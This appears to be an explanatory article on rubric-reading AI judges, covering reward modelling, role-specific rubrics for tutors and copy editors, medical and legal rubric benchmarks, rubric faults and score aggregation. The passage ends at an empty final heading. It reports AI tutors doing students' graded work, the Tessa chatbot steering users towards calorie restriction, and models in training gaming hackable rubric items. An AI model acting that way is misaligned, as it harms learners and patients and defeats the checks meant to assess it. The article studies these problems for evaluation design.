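# Rubric-reading AI judges and role-specific standards

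## What is a rubric-reading judge, and why give it a role's standard?

A rubric-reading judge is a language model that scores another model's responses against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The judge receives the rubric along with each response. Developers use the scores to test language models and, increasingly, to train them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational measurement. A rubric can set out what counts as acting well in a particular role, such as tutor, clinical assistant or copy editor, so the same response may score high in one role and low in another.

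A student has to write a short personal response to a documentary about automation and the future of work. The student gives an AI assistant a few lines of notes and asks, "could you write this short response adding in some important details". The assistant returns a polished text, ready to hand in. The exchange comes from StudyChat, a public collection of university students' conversations with an AI tutor. Venkatesh (2026) points out in *Interaction Readiness* that nothing in the assistant's text is toxic, unsafe or obviously false. The text would be good work from a copy editor, but it is a failure from a tutor, because the assignment exists to make the student compose a response. A tutor would do better to ask which scene provoked the student's reaction, or to help put the notes in order. We call these two replies the finished text and the coaching reply below.

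### What preference training does with the two replies

Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to teach a model which reply to give. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Annotators see a prompt x and two responses, and mark the response they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model r(x, y), a neural network that takes the prompt and one response y and outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model that will talk to students so that its responses earn higher numbers from r.

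Fitting r requires a link between numbers and choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula provides it. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88 per cent chance. Developers fit the model by looking for the network weights that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this method determines relative scores but not their absolute level, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

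Now suppose that two groups of annotators compare the replies to the student. One group has a tutoring service in mind and always picks the coaching reply, while the other has an editing service in mind and always picks the finished text. Nobody records which group made which comparison. Matching the tutoring group's choices requires r(x, coaching) to be higher than r(x, finished), and matching the editing group's requires it to be lower. No single function can satisfy both conditions for the same x, so the fitted function is a compromise. If 70 per cent of the comparisons come from the tutoring group, the formula gives 0.7 for the coaching reply at the best fit, which means r(x, coaching) exceeds r(x, finished) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

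Reinforcement learning then magnifies the compromise. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the optimal model under such a penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the coaching reply by more than 4,700. Unless the starting model very strongly favored finished texts, a 70–30 split among annotators therefore produces a model that almost never hands one over, even to customers of the editing service.

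In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for influences on the labels that are missing from the reward model's input, such as differences in the criteria annotators apply. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This produces a single ordering, whatever mixture of standards the annotators used. The problem arises in practice with a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. When developers pool them, the reward model's input doesn't include which standard the rater was using.

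### Putting the role's standard into the input

The remedy is to tell the reward function which role applies. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that annotators agree on only about 65 per cent of two-way comparisons, and attribute part of the disagreement to unstated context. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response flips when the stated context changes, so a model can do well only by using the context. Existing models used it to some extent, but not fully. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that the team trained on such reversals did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, both much stronger general models at the time.

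In principle, a stated context as short as the word "tutor" is enough for one reward model to rank the two film replies in either order, depending on the role. But with only the label, the model has to rely on whatever it learned in training about what tutors do. A rubric-reading judge, written J(x, y, R), also receives the standard itself at scoring time, where R is the text of the role's rubric. The tutor's R might contain the criterion "does not write work on which the student will be assessed", and the copy editor's R might contain "delivers a complete text within the word limit". J should score the coaching reply higher under the tutor's rubric and the finished text higher under the copy editor's, with no change to its weights. Such a judge also writes an assessment before it gives its score, whereas a scalar reward model returns only the number.

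J still has weights, though, and they also affect the score. In the notation of *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, the rubric is an input alongside the prompt and the responses, and the reward function keeps its learned parameters. The norm therefore depends on both the text of R and how the judge reads it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators, and stress that a training pipeline never uses the rubric without the judge. By the same reasoning, two judges with the same rubric are also two evaluators. The paper gives the example of a rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. A judge may still give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

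Venkatesh observes that giving a student the syntax of a Python function may help the student reach the part of an assignment that counts, while writing the film response may replace that part. The criterion against writing assessed work doesn't distinguish between these cases. Whether it forbids the line of Python depends on what the judge counts as assessed work, which a short rubric often won't specify.

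### Why a role's standard should be the target

This shows how a developer could hold an assistant to a role's standard, but not that the developer should. The student in the film case would presumably have preferred the finished text.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and those preferences change with context and over time. A system designed to match them therefore has no stable target, and some of the preferences it matches may be unacceptable on other grounds. They propose that when an AI system serves a person in a particular role, developers should align it with the normative criteria appropriate to that role. For a general-purpose assistant, the criterion is the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's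 longer-term values as well as the immediate request.

They add that preference training already works this way, despite its name. Developers usually ask annotators which response is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. The answers are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, about how good a response is as an instance of something. An annotator who would let a machine write all their essays can still mark the coaching reply as better tutoring. On this view, the comparisons are evidence of a standard that a machine can learn approximately, and the system is judged by that standard.

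Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standard, and they expect different standards for different systems, as with self-driving cars that follow the rules of the road. For a tutor, those people would include students, teachers and the schools that give the marks. This step in the argument favours written rubrics in particular, because teachers and students can argue about a rubric sentence on assessed work but can hardly negotiate over a network's weights or many thousands of comparisons. The rest of the argument applies equally to a scalar reward model, which would also aim at the tutor's standard if it were fitted only to comparisons by good tutors.

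### How much of a role fits into words

The argument for rubrics assumes that people who are good at a role can write down what being good at it involves. People have long doubted this. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) summarises two sources of that doubt, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that people often know more than they can state and Dreyfus's account of skill, in which advanced expertise becomes intuitive and hard to put into rules. Teaching seems to be an example. According to *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), experienced teachers may apply implicit criteria before or alongside the formal rubric, and markers disagree with one another, and with their own earlier marks, even when they have detailed criteria.

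Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure what written criteria leave out. They gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including code that maintainers merged, papers that conferences accepted and stories that readers upvoted, and set up 42 prediction tasks. For each task, they compared two models. One saw only scores on explicit criteria, assigned by either a program or a language-model judge. The other was trained directly on the texts and the human choices, and it predicted people's choices better in nearly every task. Explicit criteria missed 34 to 39 per cent of the predictable preference in creative writing and peer review, and up to 26 per cent in mathematics and 28 per cent in coding.

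Longer rubrics did not close the gap. For upvotes on short stories, raising the number of criteria from 8 to 144 increased the chance of ranking a more popular story above a less popular one from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. The model trained on examples levelled off at about 0.73, even after the team corrected for misleading cues such as when or where a text appeared. The team estimated that a perfect judge would add at most 0.031.

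This is serious evidence against the idea that a rubric can capture everything people value in a piece of writing. It is less clear how far this applies to roles. Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, and say only that they have ruled out several other explanations. They also did not test judgments of whether somebody acted well as a tutor or a clinician. The gap tended to be smallest where experts picked the best work and largest where crowds voted. With stories, it disappeared for best-of lists, while criteria captured only 57 per cent of the predictable preference in crowd ratings. A role's standard probably resembles expert judgment more than a popular vote, which is some reason to expect that more of it can be put into words.

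The loss is also probably uneven across a role, because some parts are harder to write down than others. Anyone can write down that a tutor should not produce the film response for the student, but a good tutor may be unable to explain how they know which question will get a particular student to say something of their own about the film.

### Where the idea came from, and what it promises

Written standards were used in model training before judges read them at scoring time. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of responses using a short list of principles. They then trained a preference model on the comparisons and used it as the reward, so the principles were absorbed into the preference model's weights. In 2023, G-Eval and MT-Bench used language models to grade open-ended output. Prometheus, which *Auto-Rubric* (2025) cites as a specialised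 evaluator, appeared the same year. Chen and colleagues date the large-scale use of checklists and rubrics as reward signals to 2025. RewardAnything, a judge built to apply principles that were not in its training data, is part of the same development.

The Anthropic researchers wanted their method to make the principles that govern a model's behaviour more transparent, and to let them change the objective without collecting new human labels. These are now the main benefits expected of rubric-reading judges.

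A transparent rubric should let a parent, a school or a regulator audit the tutor by reading which norms shaped the scores. It should also be easy to edit. Suppose a school decides that its tutor may write out the film response for a student who dictates it because of a motor impairment. With a scalar reward model, the developer has to gather fresh comparisons and fit r again, whereas with J, somebody adds a line to R. Both uses depend on the judge's scores following the text of R, including any new line. Editing also requires that, after further training, the new line changes what the tutor does when the next student brings a few lines of notes.

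## How is a role's standard written as a rubric?

Naming a role does not tell a judge what to check. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association deployed a chatbot called Tessa as a supportive companion for people with eating disorders. Tessa directed users towards restricting calories and monitoring their weight, and it eventually went offline. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure with role theory's distinction between a prescribed role, which is what someone is assigned to do, and an enacted role, which is what they actually do. Tessa's prescribed role was companion, but it enacted the role of weight-loss coach. A rubric has to describe the prescribed role in enough detail for a judge to notice when the assistant is enacting a different one.

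### From the role to scoreable items

Venkatesh recommends writing an "interaction specification" before anyone evaluates the assistant. This specification covers how the assistant should behave. What the assistant should know goes in a separate content specification, so a school can tighten its rule on graded work without changing the course material.

The specification starts with the role's purpose, which for a tutor is to help students learn and complete assignments without replacing their work. This purpose determines the limits of the tutor's authority. The tutor may explain, debug and ask guiding questions, but may not write a graded reflective response. Next, the writer lists recurring situations, such as confusion, repeated errors, deadline pressure and requests for direct answers. In boundary cases, where it is unclear what help is right, Venkatesh's tutor offers structure, examples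 or partial feedback instead of a final submission. The writer also sets a tone and a procedure for repairing breakdowns. For example, when a student is lost, the tutor should acknowledge the confusion, ask what the student has tried and change strategy.

To turn these aims into a rubric, the writer has to replace each one with something visible in the text, because a judge that sees one reply cannot check whether the student learned anything. For *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of open-ended questions on Chinese law, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their legal experts rules for this step. Each criterion should test one requirement, allow only two verdicts (satisfied or not) and be checkable from the response alone. The criteria should not score the same legal point twice or demand things the question doesn't call for. Under these rules, a tutor's duty to "support independent thinking" might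 become "asks the student to attempt the next step before showing it".

Each item then needs a weight. For *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then pick a number between −10 and 10. The experts reserved 8 to 10 for requirements a response must meet to address the request at all, and 1 to 3 for optional improvements.

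A prohibition can be written as a positive item ("does not write the essay") or as a fault with negative points ("writes the essay"). The negative form can confuse a judge, because a response that satisfies the criterion is a bad one. The judge's instructions in LEXRUBRIC therefore include worked examples of negative items that a good response does not trigger. In either form, points earned elsewhere can outweigh a violation. *REAT* (2026), a framework for mathematics tutoring, goes further by capping a category's score after a major failure, such as pseudo-scaffolding, in which the tutor asks a question and immediately answers it.

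### What a tutor without a specification did

Venkatesh derives the specification from four operations that any assistant in a role must perform: understanding the purpose of the exchange, calibrating authority, managing tone and repairing breakdowns. To see how an assistant performs them, Venkatesh randomly sampled 50 of the 937 conversations in StudyChat. Students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst held these conversations in autumn 2024 while working on programming assignments for an artificial intelligence course. The assistant apparently ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its only known instruction was to be a "helpful assistant".

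Each conversation got a code for each operation. "Pass" meant adequate conduct, "fail-soft" a partial or recoverable lapse, and "fail-hard" a consequential failure that a competent tutor would have avoided. Repair had a fourth code, for conversations where nothing broke down. Six yes-or-no flags recorded recurring trouble, such as a student asking the same question again or getting stuck without the assistant noticing.

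Most conversations failed at least one operation. The most common failure was authority, which the assistant failed more often than it passed, and usually badly. It often understood what the student wanted but still did too much of the work. It almost never missed the student's purpose while staying within the tutor's role.

A tutor that behaved well could still give wrong answers. One student had installed version 1.0.0 of OpenAI's programming library and was getting errors. The assistant read the error messages, kept to the problem and didn't lecture, but it repeatedly recommended commands from before version 1.0. This conversation could pass a rubric for tutoring conduct, so a tutor's accuracy needs a separate check.

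Five trained raters applied the scheme to a subset of the conversations and agreed about 75 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for a new scheme, but the figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If two raters each gave "pass" to 80 per cent of conversations at random, they would agree on 68 per cent of them. The sample is also small and comes from one course, and Venkatesh does not use it to estimate how often AI tutors fail in general.

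The finding on authority is also limited because nobody had told the assistant where a tutor's authority ends. It is therefore not surprising that the assistant overstepped, and Venkatesh did not test whether a written specification would have prevented this. One conversation suggests that a specification might have helped. A student shared a notebook, told the assistant not to complete anything in it, and then made one narrow request at a time, and the assistant kept to those limits throughout.

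### A rubric for the film response

The tutor's rubric for the student with the film assignment can be short. The table below gives its four criteria, with weights that add up to 10, and the changes that would turn it into a copy editor's rubric.

| Item | Weight | Tutor | Copy editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | Identifies what the task is meant to teach | Identifies what the text is for and who will read it |
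| C2 | 4 | Does not write text ready to submit | Delivers a complete text within the word limit |
| C3 | 3 | Gives a concrete next step from the student's notes | Keeps the author's points and flags any added detail for approval |
| C4 | 1 | Fits the student's tone | Fits the author's tone |

C1 comes from the role's purpose and C2 from the limits of its authority. C2 has the largest weight because a tutor who writes the response defeats the purpose of the assignment. But C2 alone would reward a tutor who refused to help at all, so C3 requires something the student can act on, such as a question about the scene behind one of the notes.

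The copy editor's rubric reverses C2. C1 and C3 change because an editor serves the text and its readers rather than the student's learning. The student had asked the assistant to add "some important details", and an editor would want the author to approve them. C4 keeps almost the same wording, but it now covers the voice of the edited text rather than how the tutor speaks to the student.

### One rubric for the role or one for each request

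A rubric for a whole role has to use terms that work for requests its writer has never seen. C2 could apply to any graded writing, but C3 applies only when the student has notes. In a programming course, someone would also have to decide whether a ten-line function counts as "text ready to submit". A rubric for a single request can use a specific criterion, such as "does not write the student's reaction to the documentary".

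Many developers combine general criteria with more specific ones. *CSTutorBench* (2026), which tests small models as programming tutors for middle-school students, applies seven criteria to every question and adds one that depends on the type of question. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations and rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025, has 34 "consensus" criteria for critical behaviour such as referring emergencies, and many more that physicians wrote for individual conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-generated medical overviews. Of the 41,180 criteria used, 85 per cent were specific to one conversation.

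Part of a role's standard seems stable enough to write once. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compared the criteria of four educational benchmarks and found the same concern under different names. One benchmark records "telling", another records "answer leakage", and a third checks that the tutor guides the student without giving the answer. *MMTutorBench* (2025) writes a separate rubric for each mathematics problem, but every rubric penalises handing over the full solution.

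The choice affects how easily people can read and change the standard. A parent can read four criteria, and a school can change one of them for every student at once. Nobody will read tens of thousands of request-specific criteria to find out which norms they contain. To add the exemption for students who dictate their work, a school would have to find every one of those criteria that conflicts with it.

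### Who writes the rubrics in medicine and law

HealthBench is the best-known example of a professional role's standard written as a rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it in detail with its own rubrics for Chinese medical practice. PRBench and LEXRUBRIC apply the same approach to law.

| Rubrics | Writers | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 conversations, 48,562 criteria | Positive or negative points |
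| ClinConsensus | 141 physicians | 2,500 cases, 30 criteria each | None |
| PRBench | 182 law and finance professionals | 1,100 tasks, 19,356 criteria | −10 to 10 |
| LEXRUBRIC | Legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the national bar examination | 649 questions, 12,337 criteria | −10 to 10 |

The medical and legal teams work in similar ways. In LEXRUBRIC, experts first agreed on eight general standards, on matters such as urgent deadlines, missing facts, the user's legal expertise and requests to abuse legal procedure. For each question, several experts then drafted criteria independently and merged their drafts. ClinConsensus's physicians drew on a bank of 73 general criteria, but about 42 per cent of the criteria they wrote appear in only one case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) split the work among 14 clinicians.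 Two set the principles, seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence behind them and two settled disputes. The wording of the criteria also matches the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different requirements.

Having experts write rubrics is slow and expensive. Annotating 872 legal questions cost about $154,000, or roughly $177 each, and only 649 of them made it into the benchmark. Each ClinConsensus case took a physician 8 to 16 hours to write, plus 2 to 4 hours of review. Some teams therefore start from a machine's draft, although model-written rubrics tend to differ from human ones. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a language model drafts a rubric from a physician's original reply. Physicians then add missing criteria, correct weights and remove items that fit only the reply's original wording. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) generated its rubrics with a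 script and published results before physicians had finished reviewing the rubrics.

Weights are harder to justify than criteria. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. The levels in PRBench at least make a rubric writer commit to a reason. ClinConsensus avoids the problem by weighting all criteria equally, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in the seriousness of clinical errors.

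Quality checks can also introduce assumptions. For LEXRUBRIC, Chen and colleagues scored the answers of three models of different sizes from the same family, and flagged a question for revision when the scores clearly did not rise with model size. This catches vague criteria, but it could also remove a sound rubric on which the largest model really did worse, for instance because it was overconfident. For PRBench, independent experts reviewed the criteria instead and accepted 93.9 per cent, which is good evidence that the listed criteria are valid but weaker evidence that none are missing.

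Professionals wrote these rubrics, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted everyone affected by a standard to negotiate it, which here would include patients and clients. The rubrics also cover content far more than conduct. In LEXRUBRIC, about 66 per cent of the criteria concern legal accuracy or reasoning and 4 per cent concern ethics and safety. A model could score well on most of such a rubric and still make the kind of mistake Venkatesh found most often.

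### What happens to discretion

A good practitioner judges when to help directly, when to hold back and what to leave out. This discretion is hard to turn into a checkable rubric item.

The clearest problem is how a rubric treats omissions. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the ClinConsensus cases and a separate group of physicians score the answers, which met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria. Inexperience may explain some of the omissions, since 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote or scored answers were residents. But doctors also keep answers short on purpose, and a list of 30 desirable points gives no credit for brevity. Eleven language models met 40 to 52 per cent of the criteria on the full benchmark, but a stricter model-based judge graded them, so the two results are not directly comparable.

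Some teams correct for this. MedRealMM includes length limits because the consultation platform that supplied its cases requires physicians to be brief. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases for clinicians, adjusts its scores for length. These corrections discourage padding, but they don't help a judge determine whether a doctor left out the right things.

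It is also difficult to specify when a tutor should help directly. REAT gives a tutor zero for scaffolding if it hands over the answer. A rule that strict can fail good tutoring, such as supplying the line of Python in Venkatesh's example. The writer could instead forbid direct answers "where inappropriate", but then the judge has to decide when they are inappropriate, which the rubric was supposed to specify. One of the general criteria in ClinConsensus has this problem. Under it, the assistant should recommend medical attention only when there are "reasonable medical indications", but the criterion doesn't define "reasonable".

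Two papers offer partial solutions. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which covers students with challenging behaviour, lists several evidence-based strategies and passes a reply that clearly applies any one of them. It argues that requiring several at once could favour broad and abstract replies. Accepting any one strategy leaves the tutor free to choose, but doesn't test whether the choice was the best one for that moment. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs its rubric-writing model to check the reasoning rather than the conclusion when a medical claim is debatable. For decisions that affect safety, it adds a fixed item checking that a dangerous recommendation is absent. It seems sensible to set strict rules where an error would be serious and leave room for judgment elsewhere.

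Timing is harder to capture in a rubric. Ting and colleagues classified each supporter turn in conversations about mental well-being by the role the supporter took, such as affirming, reflecting or directing. The role changed from one turn to the next 62 per cent of the time when the supporter was a person, compared with 36 per cent when it was an AI. A judge scoring a single reply against a rubric can check whether a tutor asked a question, but not whether it was the fifth question in a row to a student who needed an explanation.

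### How rubrics go wrong

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RIFT, a taxonomy of nine rubric faults. They started from 85 rubrics, some written by experts and some by models, and collected 255 expert annotations. In the first of four rounds, three experts criticised each rubric without predefined categories. GPT-5.2 grouped the criticisms into candidate faults, which the experts revised and then tested on further rubrics until no new faults appeared. The middle column below paraphrases the paper's illustrations, and the last column shows the same fault in a rubric for a tutor.

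| Fault | Illustration | In a tutor's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary should be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | "Is supportive" |
| Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but there is no answer key | "Describes the film correctly", with no information about the film |
| Non-atomic | One item covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, brevity and interest | "Asks a question, is friendly and makes no errors" |
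| Missing criteria | The task requires a subject line, but no item checks for it | No item about doing the student's work |
| Rigid | A program must use one particular library when others would work | "Asks exactly three questions" |
| Redundant criteria | Three items all reward clear writing | "Does not write the response" and "leaves the writing to the student" |
| Hackable | Ten pros and ten cons earn full marks, relevant or not | One point for every question |
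| Misaligned | A haiku must include academic citations | "Delivers a complete text" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | A memo's filename earns 5 points and its recommendation 1 | Tone earns 5 points and C2 earns 1 |

A rubric item can mishandle discretion by being either subjective or rigid. RIFT recommends fixing subjective language by adding examples or a decision rule, but a rule that is too narrow makes the item rigid.

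Some rubrics written by experts also have faults. Aich and colleagues examined 60 such rubrics for professional and computing tasks, and could compare the criteria's weights with ratings of their importance in 48. In 10 of those 48, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. The ratings came from a panel of five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so a human panel might disagree about some of these cases.

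Asking a model to proofread a rubric is unreliable. The team inserted faults into the 60 rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the sound rubrics as sound. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the inserted fault 75 per cent of the time, but it compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which a school checking a new rubric wouldn't have.

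The tutor's rubric for the film response has several of these weaknesses. C1 is ungrounded unless the judge also receives the teacher's aims for the assignment. C2 needs a rule for scoring a polished paragraph with one sentence left blank. C3 is hackable if "tell me more about your notes" counts as a concrete step, and C4 depends on how the judge interprets "fits". No item covers accuracy or repair. The weights may also be wrong, since a reply that breaks C2 can still earn the other 6 of the 10 points. The aggregation rule determines whether breaking C2 fails the reply outright or only lowers its score.

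## How does the judge turn criteria into one score?

Some developers ask the judge for a verdict on each criterion and have a program add up the verdicts. Others give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The choice changes the scores and determines whether anyone can later work out where a score came from.

### What happens in one scoring call

The judge reads a text prompt and writes a text answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge prompts used when training models on medical and scientific questions. One begins by telling the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 by how well it satisfies the rubric. The user's request, the response and the criteria follow, each between labelled markers. The judge must begin its answer with a short block of JSON, a format that programs can read, containing only the rating. A program extracts the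 number, rescales it to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

This judge gives its rating without an assessment, so nobody can read why a reply got a 7. Other prompts require more than a rating. One in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, has the judge write an analysis and a verdict of "Met" or "Not Met" for each HealthBench criterion in turn. The prompt also includes rules for interpreting criteria, including how to score negative items. Under one rule, a response need not mention every example that a criterion lists after "such as". These rules affect every verdict, so anyone auditing a tutor's rubric would need to read the judge's prompt as well.

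Shan and Shao (2026) write in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that yes-or-no verdicts are easy to add up but coarse, while free-text critiques express more but are hard to turn into a number. Graded levels fall in between. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge can award 0, 0.5 or 1 on criteria that need judgment. For example, a polished film response with one sentence left blank might earn half credit on C2.

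The program that reads the verdicts can also fail. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for 1,400 judgments in JSON. Only 181 were valid as written, but 1,399 were readable once the program added missing outer brackets. Without that repair, a developer who scored unreadable judgments as zero would have replaced most of the model's verdicts with zeros.

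Some developers use the judge's probabilities as well as its written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each possible rating. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses these probabilities to calculate an expected rating on a scale from 1 to 5. If a judge gives a probability of 0.3 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5, the expected rating is 3.8, which rescales to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A narrower spread of probabilities indicates a more confident judge, and when two judges score the same response, the method gives more weight to the more confident one.

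Other judges, called "decision models", write no reasoning and return only a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two of them with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 verdicts that people had also given. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, compared general-purpose models with and without written reasoning, and the reasoning did seem to help. A school that chose a decision model for its low cost would have no analysis to read when a teacher disputed a verdict.

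### One reply, a pair or a list

The calls described so far score one response at a time. A judge can also read two responses together and pick the better one, overall or on each criterion. This can help with a criterion like C4, since it is easier to tell which of two replies better fits a student's tone than whether one reply fits well enough. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes a mixed form, where the judge scores one response on each criterion while reading another as a reference.

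Comparing responses in pairs takes many more calls to the judge than scoring each one alone. Gunjal and colleagues' training method, for example, generates 16 responses to each prompt, so scoring them takes 16 calls and comparing every pair takes 120. A judge could instead rank all 16 in one long prompt, but then the score for one response may depend on which others are in the list.

The order in which the judge sees two responses can also affect its choice. In one of Pan, Xia and colleagues' tests, the model GLM-4-9B compared 1,345 pairs in which neither response was better in every respect. In 766 of them, it chose whichever response came first in both orders. Judging each pair in both orders reveals this problem but takes twice as many judgments.

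Single scores avoid the problem of order, but their level depends on the judge. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two judges checked 989 reports by AI research agents and agreed on 85.4 per cent of more than 81,000 verdicts. One judge's scores were 8 points lower on average, but the two ranked the agents almost identically. Of the 36 pairs of agents that one judge separated by more than a point, the other reversed only one. Each agent's score was an average over many reports, so rankings of individual replies would be less stable.

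A uniform shift like this does little harm in training methods like the one Gunjal and colleagues use, which compare each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. But if a school required its tutor to score at least 0.7, the tutor could pass with one judge and fail with another.

### Adding up the verdicts

Explicit aggregation turns separate verdicts into a score with a weighted sum. In Gunjal and colleagues' version,

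score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between rubrics of different lengths.

The tutor's weights for C1 to C4 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, and they give different scores to two replies to the student with the film assignment. In reply A, the assistant writes the student's response in a friendly tone and suggests adding one more scene from the notes. It passes C3 (a concrete next step) and C4 (tone) but fails C1 (the purpose of the task) and C2 (no text ready to submit), so it scores (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. In reply B, the assistant curtly explains that the exercise is about the student's own reaction and asks which scene prompted the first note. It fails only C4, so it scores (2 + 4 + 3)/10 = 0.9.

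These scores depend on the formula as well as the weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for rubrics that include faults with negative weights. The formula divides the net points by the total of the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If C2 becomes a fault worth −4, the positive weights total 6. Reply A then earns 4 points, loses 4 and scores 0, while reply B scores 5/6, or 0.83.

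The same paper warns that a model in training may learn to offset failing a critical criterion by earning points on easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria so that a reply earns their combined weight only if it passes them all. A stricter rule gives zero to any reply that fails C2. The table applies four rules to replies A and B and to two others, a finished text that passes everything except C2 and a curt refusal that passes only C2.

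| Reply | Weighted sum | C2 as a fault worth −4 | C2 and C3 grouped | Zero if C2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: text with a suggestion | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: curt coaching | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Text that fails only C2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Reply B scores highest under every rule, but the order of the other replies depends on the rule. The weighted sum gives reply A and the refusal the same score, which seems wrong for a tutor, since reply A does the student's work and the refusal gives no help. Grouping C2 with C3 gives the refusal no credit. The strict rule ranks the refusal above any reply that includes a finished text, however thoughtful. A school might reasonably prefer either of these last two rules, so the choice of rule is part of the role standard and belongs in the published rubric.

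Some criteria also depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises rules that add up such criteria as if they were independent. For example, reply A probably doesn't deserve credit for a next step when it has already written the assignment. If C3 counted only when C2 was met, reply A's score would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

Even with a plain sum, a criterion's effective weight may differ from its declared weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies judges that return a probability for each criterion instead of a yes or no. Such a judge may separate good responses from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to replies that pass C4 (tone) and 0.05 to those that fail, but 0.6 and 0.4 on C1 (purpose). Passing C4 then adds 0.9 points before division, while passing C1 adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Tone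 therefore affects the score more than purpose does, although the rubric gives it half the weight.

The weights also determine how much a wrong verdict changes the score. An error on C2 moves it by 0.4 and one on C4 by 0.1. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges agreed on about 81 per cent of verdicts on criteria with the two higher weights and 74 per cent on those with the lowest, so they disagreed somewhat more often where a verdict had the least effect on the score. But for the best of the three systems they assessed, agreement was particularly weak on the core criteria, which suggests that judging may get harder as the trained model improves.

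### Leaving the overall mark to the judge

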